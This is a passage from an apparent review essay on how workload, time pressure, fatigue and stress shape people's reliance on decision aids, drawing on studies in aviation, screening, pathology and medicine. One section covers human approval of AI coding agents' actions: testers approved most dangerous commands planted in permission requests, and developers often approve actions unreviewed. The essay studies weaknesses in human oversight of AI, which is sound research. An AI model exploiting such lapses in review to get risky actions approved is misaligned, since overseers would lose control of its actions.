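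Much of the conflict comes from measuring trust instead of behaviour. Pearson and colleagues also recorded which route the students chose, and reliance on the map did not vary significantly with workload. They cite a 2004 study by Biros, Daly and Gunsch in which people relied more on automation when their workload was higher.

The study's design explains some of the rest. The researchers did not make the task harder for some students than for others, so they were comparing students who felt busy with students who did not. A student who found the map confusing might well have reported a higher workload and trusted the map less for that reason. The workload questionnaire also had a reliability of only 0.49, so its items did not measure one thing consistently. The students could turn to a human adviser when they doubted the map, whereas the doctor in the evening has only the ECG and her own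 judgement.

Experiments that vary the workload are more informative. In the study by Karpinsky and colleagues, harder steering lowered people's trust in the alert system but also made them look at the engines less, so lower trust did not lead to closer checking. Sato and colleagues suggest that trust falls because people whose attention is elsewhere see too little of an aid's work to judge what it can do.

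Sato and colleagues' own experiment only partly supports this explanation. Forty students did the cockpit tasks for 20 minutes with easy steering and 20 minutes with hard steering, and in each block 28 of the 40 engine alerts were real. Half the students had a demanding steering target and half a lenient one. Sato and colleagues expected harder steering to reduce trust mainly in the group with the demanding target, because those students would have less attention left for the alerts. Instead, it reduced trust in the aid's performance in the group with the lenient target but not in the other group. Task priority evidently matters, but it is still unclear how a heavier workload lowers trust.

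Trained operators show the same gap between what people say about an aid and how they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated flight tasks to do at once. The aviators could hand any task to automation, and a prompt offered to take one over when their performance slipped. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. Workload did predict whether they accepted a prompt, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. With only 17 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of trust, and trials of about five minutes gave the aviators little chance to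 learn how reliable the automation was. Even so, a drop in trust ratings does not show that people have started checking more.

Using the automation raised the aviators' scores but did not lower the workload they reported. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the tasks they had handed over. If so, the unchanged workload was partly a good sign, because when an aid makes work feel much easier, part of the reason may be that people have stopped checking what it does.

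### Hard cases

A single difficult case can be demanding even without competing tasks. In the shape-sorting experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the aid's suggestions affected students' accuracy more on hard shapes, which were close to the boundary between the two categories, than on easy ones. Students were 8 percentage points less accurate after a wrong suggestion than after a correct one on hard shapes, but only 4 points less accurate on easy ones. In a second experiment, with another 36 students, the aid that was right 82% of the time improved accuracy on hard shapes and made no detectable difference on easy ones.

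This is roughly what signal detection theory predicts. The students also took into account how accurate each aid was. In the first experiment, where each session had a single aid, wrong suggestions from an aid that was right only half the time did not significantly lower the students' accuracy. In the second experiment, where the researchers mixed the aids at random, the students distinguished between them less.

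Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to study mental workload during decisions made with AI advice (*Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*). When workload was low, people relied on the AI appropriately, and together they did better than either alone. When it was high, people overrelied on the AI much more, and the combination no longer had this advantage. Explanations made no significant difference at either level.

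High workload in that experiment indicated a harder decision rather than a busy shift. Relieving a doctor of other work would give her more time to study an ECG, but that may not help if the trace is ambiguous.

### Too little work

People also supervise badly when they have almost nothing to do. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. They missed more of these after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Many automation researchers expect a similar problem in people who supervise very capable systems. They expect that a supervisor with little to do will take in less about the automated task and so be slow to take over when the system fails.

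In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied this moment of taking back control with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether to move one. For the other half, the automation moved the aircraft itself. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts over 90 minutes, and the students had to notice and resolve these themselves. Every three minutes, they rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

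Students whose automation moved the aircraft took 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though they resolved about as many of them. Underload is not a convincing explanation for the delay. These students did not report a significantly lower workload than the others, and students in both groups were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload had been higher than usual for them. Each extra point of workload above a student's own average cut the odds by a factor of 1.75, which would lower an 80% chance of resolving a conflict to about 70%. An extra point of fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.4. The best support for the underload explanation is that, among students whose automation moved the aircraft, those who were more engaged responded faster, by about 3.4 seconds for each point on the engagement scale.

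Students were also more likely to resolve a missed conflict when their trust in the automation was higher than usual for them, which does not fit easily with the idea that trust leads to neglect. However, a 2022 experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, with the same kind of students and the more powerful automation, found that rising trust slowed people down and that workload had no effect. The new experiment reproduced neither result. Wider research supports the finding that more powerful automation slows the return to manual control, but the links with self-reported trust and workload are too inconsistent to predict when a particular operator will fail.

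### Approval requests from AI agents

AI coding agents write and run software for people, and many ask for permission before running a command or opening a file. Like the volunteers in the simulated cockpits, the person supervising has competing tasks. Dangerous requests are also rare, as the double jumps were in Mackworth's experiment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

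The testers therefore approved 86.4% of the requests they should have refused. That figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Some of the decline over a session may also have occurred because testers who approved quickly got through more requests and so made more of the later decisions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a professional should have recognised these commands as dangerous, and very few testers stopped them.

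Ordinary users of the product approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that people are willing to disagree with an agent when it asks them about the direction of the work. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show neglect, because most requests are harmless and approving them is correct. The two rates also don't show how carefully people read, since plans may need correcting more often.

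People who carefully check one part of an AI's work may still approve another part without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which was not significantly higher. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards would not catch it.

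The survey also shows why agents may free up less attention than their users hope. Although 83% of the developers said that agents reduced their workload, many of them (half of the full sample) also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Handing over the programming left them with different work, such as understanding code they hadn't written and tracking changes across many files.

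### Sensible offloading and harmful neglect

Skipping a check can be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose that an aid is wrong in a share 1 − p of cases and that a check catches a share d of its errors. An uncaught error costs L, the check takes t minutes, and each minute would be worth w if the person spent it on other work. Leaving aside any correct advice that people reject after checking, a check is worthwhile when

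(1 − p) · d · L > t · w

If the aid is right 80% of the time and a two-minute check catches 60% of its errors, checking is worthwhile whenever an uncaught error would be worse than losing about 17 minutes of other work. The doctor's time is more valuable on a busy evening, but even if its value doubled, the threshold would rise only to 33 minutes of ordinary work, which matters far less than a missed heart attack. If only one in a thousand of an agent's requests is harmful, the same check is worthwhile only when the harm would be worse than losing about 56 hours of work. A programmer can then sensibly approve edits without reading them if they are easy to undo, but should still read a command that could delete a company's database.

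Whether offloading is sensible therefore depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious an error would be. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers were somewhat more careful when errors could be more serious. 21% often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let them use the internet and connected tools that way. However, developers working on safety-critical systems reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The drone operators' behaviour is also hard to defend, unless acting on a false alert had very minor consequences for them.

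People can't always tell whether they are skipping checks deliberately or without thinking. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some skipped checks deliberately when little was at stake, but one said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." In the experiment that followed, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, sometimes after running checks too general to reveal them.

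A record of past approvals is also an unreliable guide to a user's preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that learned from such a record could treat requests the user approved without proper review as ones the user wanted to allow.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes more direct tests of whether people check an agent's work. An employer can plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many of the errors people catch, or see whether people spend longer reviewing more complicated actions. Short reviews of simple, reversible actions may be a sensible way to offload work. But if people spend no longer on a change to a live payment system than on a corrected spelling mistake, they are probably not checking either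 change.

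## Time pressure and the order of advice

If people approve an AI's advice without checking it, their employer can make them give their own answer before they see the advice. The doctor's software, for example, could hide its recommendation until she had recorded her own reading of the ECG. This arrangement is "advice after", while in "advice first" she sees the recommendation along with the ECG.

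Answering first takes time, and by six in the evening she has little left. Time pressure might make it more valuable to give her the advice after she answers, because a hurried person is more tempted to skip the check, or less practical, because she has no time for the extra step. The effect also depends on whether she runs out of time before she can read the trace, or after reading it but before she can think again when the AI disagrees with her.

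### Searching images against the clock

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray image of luggage. People worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with an aid of low reliability. In one experiment, the advice appeared before people inspected the image, and the shorter time lowered performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice appeared after the inspection, and the shorter time lowered performance only for people working alone.

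Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the effect of time pressure only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. One possible reason is that advice given first changes the inspection itself, since someone who has just read that a bag is safe may spend even less time looking at it. Advice given afterwards doesn't affect the inspection and lets the person correct some mistakes. But the two orders were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is weaker than the comparison between 4.5 and 9 seconds.

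The same researchers' later work suggests that "only" is too strong. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched a simulated medical image for target letters, using the mouse to uncover it. Time pressure lowered the sensitivity of people working alone, but not of people with a highly reliable aid. People with the aid also searched less, so they evidently had its advice while they were still searching. Rieger and Manzey took the shorter search as a sign that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. If so, the aid protected them from time pressure because they relied on it, and it would not protect them when its advice was wrong.

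People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone in the luggage experiments, and always did worse in the medical ones. Time pressure doesn't explain this gap, which appeared in the medical task at both levels of pressure. In-Mind suggests other reasons, including that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and that they underestimate an accurate system even after seeing its performance figures.

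An aid may also be of little help. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. In half the trials, the novices first saw advice from an aid that was right 85% of the time. Across all trials, they judged 90.4% of bags correctly with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. The group with 5 seconds made more errors mainly by missing weapons, perhaps partly because the experiment counted running out of time as "no threat". The aid slightly lowered accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%, and the group with 5 seconds showed no sign of depending on it more than the other group.

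Rieger and colleagues consider this fairly sensible, because people did better without the aid. That argument works for participants with 10 seconds, whose sensitivity was 2.81, compared with 2.59 for the aid alone. It works less well for those with 5 seconds, whose sensitivity was only 1.96, so they had good reason to rely on the aid more.

### Prescribing medicine to aliens

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders of advice directly. Online participants played doctors choosing one medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules, some of which took two steps to apply. For example, an alien with thirst, bloating and a migraine might need tranquilizers, but only if it also had low blood pressure, which participants had to infer from its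 brain fog using another rule. The AI recommended a medicine and gave the intermediate symptom, here low blood pressure, as its explanation, which participants could check against the rules on the screen.

Each alien had a best medicine, worth a full mark, and a second-best one, worth half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an accuracy of 70%. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed. Participants had no AI, advice before they answered, advice after they gave a first answer, or a mix in which one of these three arrangements was chosen at random for each puzzle. To create time pressure, the researchers showed one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien. People could continue after the 60 seconds, so they decided for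 themselves how much accuracy to give up for speed.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other shift. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). The comparison was probably blurred because people kept habits from the timed shifts when the timers were off. Those who began with an untimed shift worked faster in their second untimed shift, which came after a timed one.

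Practice could also have made them faster, but it probably doesn't explain all of the change. In the second experiment, people who had advice first and never saw a timer took an average of 76 seconds per alien over 20 minutes. People in the first experiment also worked for 20 minutes in total, but they averaged 48 seconds in untimed shifts. If the same thing happens in hospitals, the doctor may go on accepting advice quickly after the waiting room has emptied. Hockey's model also predicts this, because people avoid effort after a strain. But these participants had hurried for only five minutes at a time, so they had more likely learned a quick way of working than tired themselves out.

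For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore assigned each of 316 people to work either with or without timers for the whole 20 minutes. The table gives the averages.

| Form of help | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
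| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

When people got the advice first, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, they were also faster (p = 0.02 for both comparisons) and overrelied more (p = 0.04 for both) than people who got the advice afterwards or in a mix of the two orders. Without timers, the three groups did not differ significantly in speed or overreliance. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, with or without timers.

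When the advice came first, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points but accuracy fell by only 3. The fall was small partly because only 40% of the recommendations were second-best or wrong, so the extra overreliance affected about 7% of puzzles, and partly because following second-best advice still earned half a mark. The same change in behaviour would do more damage in a task where following any bad recommendation was as harmful as missing a heart attack.

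Some of the extra reliance was also justified. The timers cut the accuracy of people without AI from 66% to 51%, well below the AI's 70%, so they had more to gain from its advice. When the advice came first, the timers raised the gain over working alone from 11 to 23 percentage points. All three groups with advice averaged above the AI's 70%, whereas the luggage screeners mostly did worse than their aid. The AI was probably easier to improve on in the alien puzzles, because people could check each recommendation against the rules on the screen.

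People varied widely around these averages. The half of participants who overrelied least did better than both the AI and people without it, with or without timers. The half who overrelied most did not reliably beat the AI when they were timed. People who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, but personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would overrely. In the mixed group, overreliers under time pressure scored 55% on hard puzzles when advice came first and 70% when it came after, which suggests that a system could adapt the order to its user. But this comparison was exploratory and used a small part of the data.

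Getting advice only some of the time may also make people value it more. Without timers, people in the mixed group overrelied on advice given first more than people who received it with every puzzle did. Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because the timers had already raised overreliance among people who always had the advice.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

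The participants who treated the aliens were amateurs, and all the knowledge they needed was on the screen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. In the second round they saw the advice before answering, but the researchers could still compare each answer with the expert's earlier, independent one.

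If I is the expert's independent estimate, A is the AI's and F is the expert's final estimate, then

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|).

Reliance is 0 when an expert repeats her own estimate and 1 when she adopts the AI's. Mean reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

The formula ignores whether a change is toward or away from the AI's estimate, which makes this result harder to interpret. Suppose an expert first says 30%, the AI says 50%, and the expert then says 20%. She has moved away from the advice but still gets a reliance score of 0.25. People seldom give the same estimate twice, so if time pressure makes their estimates less consistent, the score can rise even if they don't rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that accounts for direction. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48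 with it, which supports a modest increase in reliance, though they did not report a test of the difference.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a similar rise, from 0.49 to 0.55, but it appears to analyse the same 560 assessments, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports that the experts were almost as confident in their answers with time pressure (3.63 out of 5) as without it (3.65), even though the AI seems to have influenced them more when they were hurried.

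Rosbach and colleagues tested whether wrong advice had overturned correct judgements by checking whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common DNA test. The experts abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, so time pressure may have made these errors larger but not more frequent. But with so few cases and such widely varying errors, the difference in size could easily be chance.

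The AI also seems to have reduced the effect of time pressure on the experts' accuracy. When they worked alone, their average error across all images rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown. With the AI, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues caution that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because each case is timed. A countdown may therefore be a poor substitute for the pressure of a full day's work.

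### Time to look and time to reconsider

When people see the AI's advice before deciding, accepting it is the quickest way to finish. If they have already answered when the advice appears, it is quickest to keep their answer, so hurrying them at that point could reduce their reliance on the AI.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long participants had to give a first answer and how long they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and counting. The effect of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision, and in general they tended to stick to their first answers.

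Showing advice after people have given their own answer can therefore cause underreliance if the deadline falls just after the advice appears. Swaroop and colleagues point to a related risk, that experts who have already put time and effort into an answer may pay less attention to the recommendation. In their own puzzles, overreliance on advice shown in this order rose only slightly when timers were added, from 36% to 44%. They could not tell how much of the time pressure people felt before the advice and how much after, so any opposing effects may have partly cancelled out.

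In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only how long participants could look at the photographs. The 129 participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own, with no time limit. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

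After 2 seconds of looking, about 63% of first answers and 78% of final answers were right. After 10 seconds, the figures were 68% and 80%. The system helped hurried people most, but people in every condition would have done much better by always accepting its advice. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after the shortest look and 14.8% after the longest. But people who make more mistakes disagree with an accurate system more often, so they have more chances to change their answers. At least part of the higher rate after the shortest look probably came from this rather than from a greater willingness to defer to the system.

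Hua and colleagues expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors but found no significant increase. This is weak reassurance, because the system made only two errors at each viewing time. On those trials, its verdict cut participants' accuracy by 44% after 2 seconds of viewing and by 31% after 10 seconds, a difference in the predicted direction. The photographs had also disappeared by the time the verdict appeared, so participants could check it only against their memory. The doctor can look at the ECG again when the AI disagrees with her. A deadline might stop her from doing so, but this experiment could not detect that harm.

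### When hurried reliance improves decisions

Relying more on an aid can improve performance if the aid is good enough. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. Their performance with it improved when the aid was highly reliable and got worse when it was not.

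The accuracy formula for decisions with two possible answers shows why. Suppose time pressure makes people follow an extra share x of the correct advice and an extra share y of the wrong advice. Their accuracy with the aid then rises only if

p · x > (1 − p) · y

where p is the aid's accuracy. The loaded user in the earlier example followed 3 percentage points more of the correct advice than the rested user and 35 points more of the wrong advice, which helps only if the aid is right more than about 92% of the time.

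The effect of time pressure also depends on how difficult the task is. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and did as well or better. In the 2013 experiment, this benefit was smaller for easy targets than for hard ones. A quick look is often enough to find an easy target, so people gain less by deferring to the aid.

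Rieger and Manzey found no improvement under time pressure in their luggage experiments, even with a highly reliable aid. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies by Rice's group used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. People with 4.5 or 5 seconds had less time to search the bag properly, but they could still search part of it, form their own opinion and overrule the aid.

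Rice and colleagues see time pressure as a possible remedy for people who rely too little on very reliable aids. This would be risky in medicine or security, where people are there to catch the aid's errors and need time to do so. If an aid is so accurate that people do best when they have no time to question it, an employer could get the same accuracy by letting the aid decide routine cases and giving people enough time for the rest.

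### What the saved time is worth

In the experiments with a fixed time for each image, people gained nothing by finishing early. The participants playing alien doctors could treat more patients if they worked faster, which changes the comparison between the two orders of advice. At the average speeds under the timers, a person with advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 for a person with advice after. Multiplying these numbers by average accuracy gives roughly 22 full marks with advice first and 17 with advice after. But the person with advice first would also lose about 8 marks through bad prescriptions, while the person with advice after would lose about 5.

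Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra time depends on what happens to the patients who have to wait. With advice after, people took 14 seconds longer per alien and were 2 percentage points more accurate, so each additional full mark took about 12 minutes. An emergency department might accept a 12-minute delay to avoid a missed heart attack, unless the delay put someone in the waiting room in greater danger. The 12-minute figure is very uncertain, though, because the difference in accuracy was not reliable. The true figure could be as low as about four minutes, or the extra time might not improve accuracy at all.

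For longer work, the better order may depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. People had 10 or 30 minutes and could use an AI chatbot throughout, only in the first third, only in the last third, or never. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and also remembered more of the documents.

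The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but hardly helped those who had the chatbot from the start. Evidently, having more time does not ensure that people use it to think for themselves. Essay writers can use a chatbot to find and summarise material without adopting its conclusion, which makes their task different from deciding on a single recommendation, and Zhi and colleagues did not measure how often people followed wrong advice. The result therefore gives a hospital reason to test showing advice after staff have first worked alone, separately for quiet and busy periods, but it does not justify showing advice first whenever the hospital is busy. The hospital would also need to measure the decisions themselves, because participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the conditions.

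## Stress, fatigue and high stakes

By six in the evening, the doctor is tired as well as hurried, and she knows that a missed heart attack could kill someone. These pressures will not necessarily make her more likely to accept whatever the AI recommends. Students who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an aid more carefully than they did when rested, and emergency doctors became less likely to open an AI tool as their shifts went on.

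### A night without sleep

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, asked 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within safe limits. Each student worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. An automated aid diagnosed faults, such as a leaking valve. Half the students then made the repair themselves, while for the rest the aid made it once they had confirmed the diagnosis.

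The researchers told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check it. Students could check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow readings and graphs. These stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which ones each student had looked at.

With the aid, students did the main task as well at night as by day, and got more than 98% of diagnoses right at the first attempt. At night, those with the more automated aid also identified faults as fast as by day, while those who received only a diagnosis were initially slower.

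The students also checked more at night. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and waited 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 by day. Sleepiness alone might explain the longer wait, but not the extra readings.

Near the end of each student's second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 36 correct ones. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, but only one of the 16 who saw it at night did. Those seven had looked at about 62% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine daytime students who caught the error had looked at all of them.

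This surprised Reichenbach and colleagues, because earlier research had suggested that sleepy operators gather less information. They think the students knew they were impaired and made up for it with extra effort, much as Hockey's model of compensatory control predicts. The students did rate their effort higher at night, but they also became slower to answer a prompt that appeared about twice a minute, though they recorded carbon dioxide levels about as reliably as before. When the researchers switched the aid off for the last 40 minutes, students who had used the more automated version took longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those who had used the simpler version did not.

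The finding about wrong advice rests on one wrong diagnosis per student. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the true difference could be much smaller than seven to one. The students were also only mildly impaired, with reaction times about 5% slower at night. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the extra checking may occur mainly when the workload is fairly low, and that people check partly to stay awake. A doctor on a quiet ward at four in the morning might therefore become more careful, but with fourteen patients waiting she might not, because she would have less effort to spare and wouldn't need the checking to stay awake.

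### Tired experts and misplaced confidence

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 36 active-duty military personnel trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. In three of four search sessions over about 24 hours, software circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each cue. They also rated their confidence in every object they reported. The software missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates the researchers kept secret for security reasons.

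Each participant did two sessions while rested, at seven in the morning and six in the evening, one with the software and one without. The table compares the rested session with the software to the two overnight sessions that followed, when participants also used it.

| | Rested | Around half past midnight | 7 a.m. the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong cues accepted (overreliance) | 27% | 21% | 23% |
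| Correct cues rejected (underreliance) | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Participants felt much sleepier overnight, but neither overreliance nor underreliance rose. For underreliance, the data favoured no change by nearly ten to one. The data on overreliance were evenly balanced between a change and no change, and average overreliance fell.

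Participants' confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. When they were rested, a randomly chosen correct detection had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen false alarm about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. By the next morning this had fallen to 70%, because participants had become more confident in their false alarms. In real missions, these ratings help determine what the navy sends to investigate an object. The doctor could have the same problem if her hospital told her to overrule the AI only when she felt sure, since late in a long shift, feeling sure might be a less reliable sign that she was right.

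Participants trusted the software less over time, but their use of its cues stayed much the same, so ratings of trust were again a poor guide to behaviour. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall in trust mainly to fatigue. But participants also became more familiar with the software's mistakes as they tired, and those mistakes might have lowered their trust even if they had slept.

The experiment also does not show that the software protected performance. Participants always had the software when they were tired, so there was no tired session without it for comparison, and it did not improve their detection even when they were rested. In earlier work by the same group, people kept up their performance overnight without any cues. Smith and colleagues therefore give more credit to training and practice than to the software. Practice may also explain why participants finished faster as the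 night went on, although some may have hurried because they wanted to go to bed.

### When doctors stop opening the tool

The students and the sonar operators had the advice in front of them. In a hospital, a doctor may have to open a program to see it, and a tired doctor may not bother. Neglect, meaning the failure to consult an available aid, differs from both overreliance and underreliance, because a doctor who never sees the advice can neither follow wrong advice nor reject correct advice. She also gets no help from the aid.

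*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* evaluation of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. Over four weeks, the researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

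If a doctor opened the system for 70% of patients at the start of a shift, a 28% reduction in the odds every hour would bring this down to 39% after four hours and 14% after eight. Yesil's confidence interval, an odds ratio from 0.62 to 0.83 per hour, would put the figure after eight hours between 5% and 34%.

Yesil blames fatigue, but the two declines need separate explanations. Doctors normally rest between shifts, so tiredness within a shift cannot by itself explain a fall over four weeks. Fading novelty is a more natural explanation, because people try a new tool out of curiosity and some then decide it is not worth the effort. Fatigue is a plausible cause of the decline within a shift, but crowding may also contribute. The department may fill up as the hours pass, and Yesil suggests that doctors stop using inessential software when emergency rooms are full. Doctors near the end of a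 shift may also have fewer new patients to diagnose. To isolate fatigue, researchers would need to compare doctors working in the same week and in equally crowded conditions who had started their shifts at different times.

Doctors were selective about when they skipped SHAKED. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which Yesil interprets as a preference for help with complex decisions. Some of the neglect may therefore have been a sensible way to save effort. The outcomes Yesil reports do not show whether doctors who skipped the system made worse decisions. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

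The developers of what appears to be the same system have made larger claims. According to American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, they said Shaked had cut the time needed to admit patients at Rambam hospital in Haifa by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Tundra Space's *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Emergency Department*, a copy of Rambam's trial registration, describes a system that uses patients' electronic records to recommend diagnoses and treatments. The developers' measures may differ from those in the evaluation, but the evaluation is better evidence about time saved because it had a parallel unit.

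The cost of neglect depends on how much the aid would have helped. If a doctor opens it for a share u of patients, then

accuracy = u × (accuracy with the aid) + (1 − u) × (accuracy alone)

as long as the patients for whom she opens it are no harder than the others. In the invented example from the start, the doctor on a busy evening was right 60% of the time alone and 83.4% with the AI. If she opened it for 68% of her patients, she would be right 75.9% of the time. At 30%, her accuracy would fall to 67.0%. A warning about AI errors would not help her, and neither would a better explanation that she could see only after opening the program. If the aid were less accurate than she was, on the other hand, she might lose nothing by ignoring it.

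### Acute stress and narrowed attention

Acute stress is the response to an immediate threat, such as a patient's collapsing blood pressure. In 1959, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that strong emotional arousal reduces the range of information that people use. At first this can help, because they ignore distractions. As arousal increases, they also start to miss information that matters for the task.

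If stress narrows attention, the effect on someone using an aid would depend on what they still focus on. If a large red recommendation dominates the screen, a stressed doctor might act on it and miss the contrary evidence in the ECG. If she is focused on the patient, she might not notice the recommendation at all. Narrowed attention could therefore cause either overreliance on the aid or neglect of it, and the aid's position might determine which.

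Researchers have hardly tested this prediction. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* describes research in which a mock job interview put 42 people under acute stress. Stress alone had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions, but stress combined with time pressure made their decisions worse. The article mentions no decision aid. In Open Forum's reprint, *How does stress affect decision making?*, the researchers caution that they had not planned to combine stress with time pressure and are trying to replicate the result. They also describe attention under stress as less focused, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stress narrows it.

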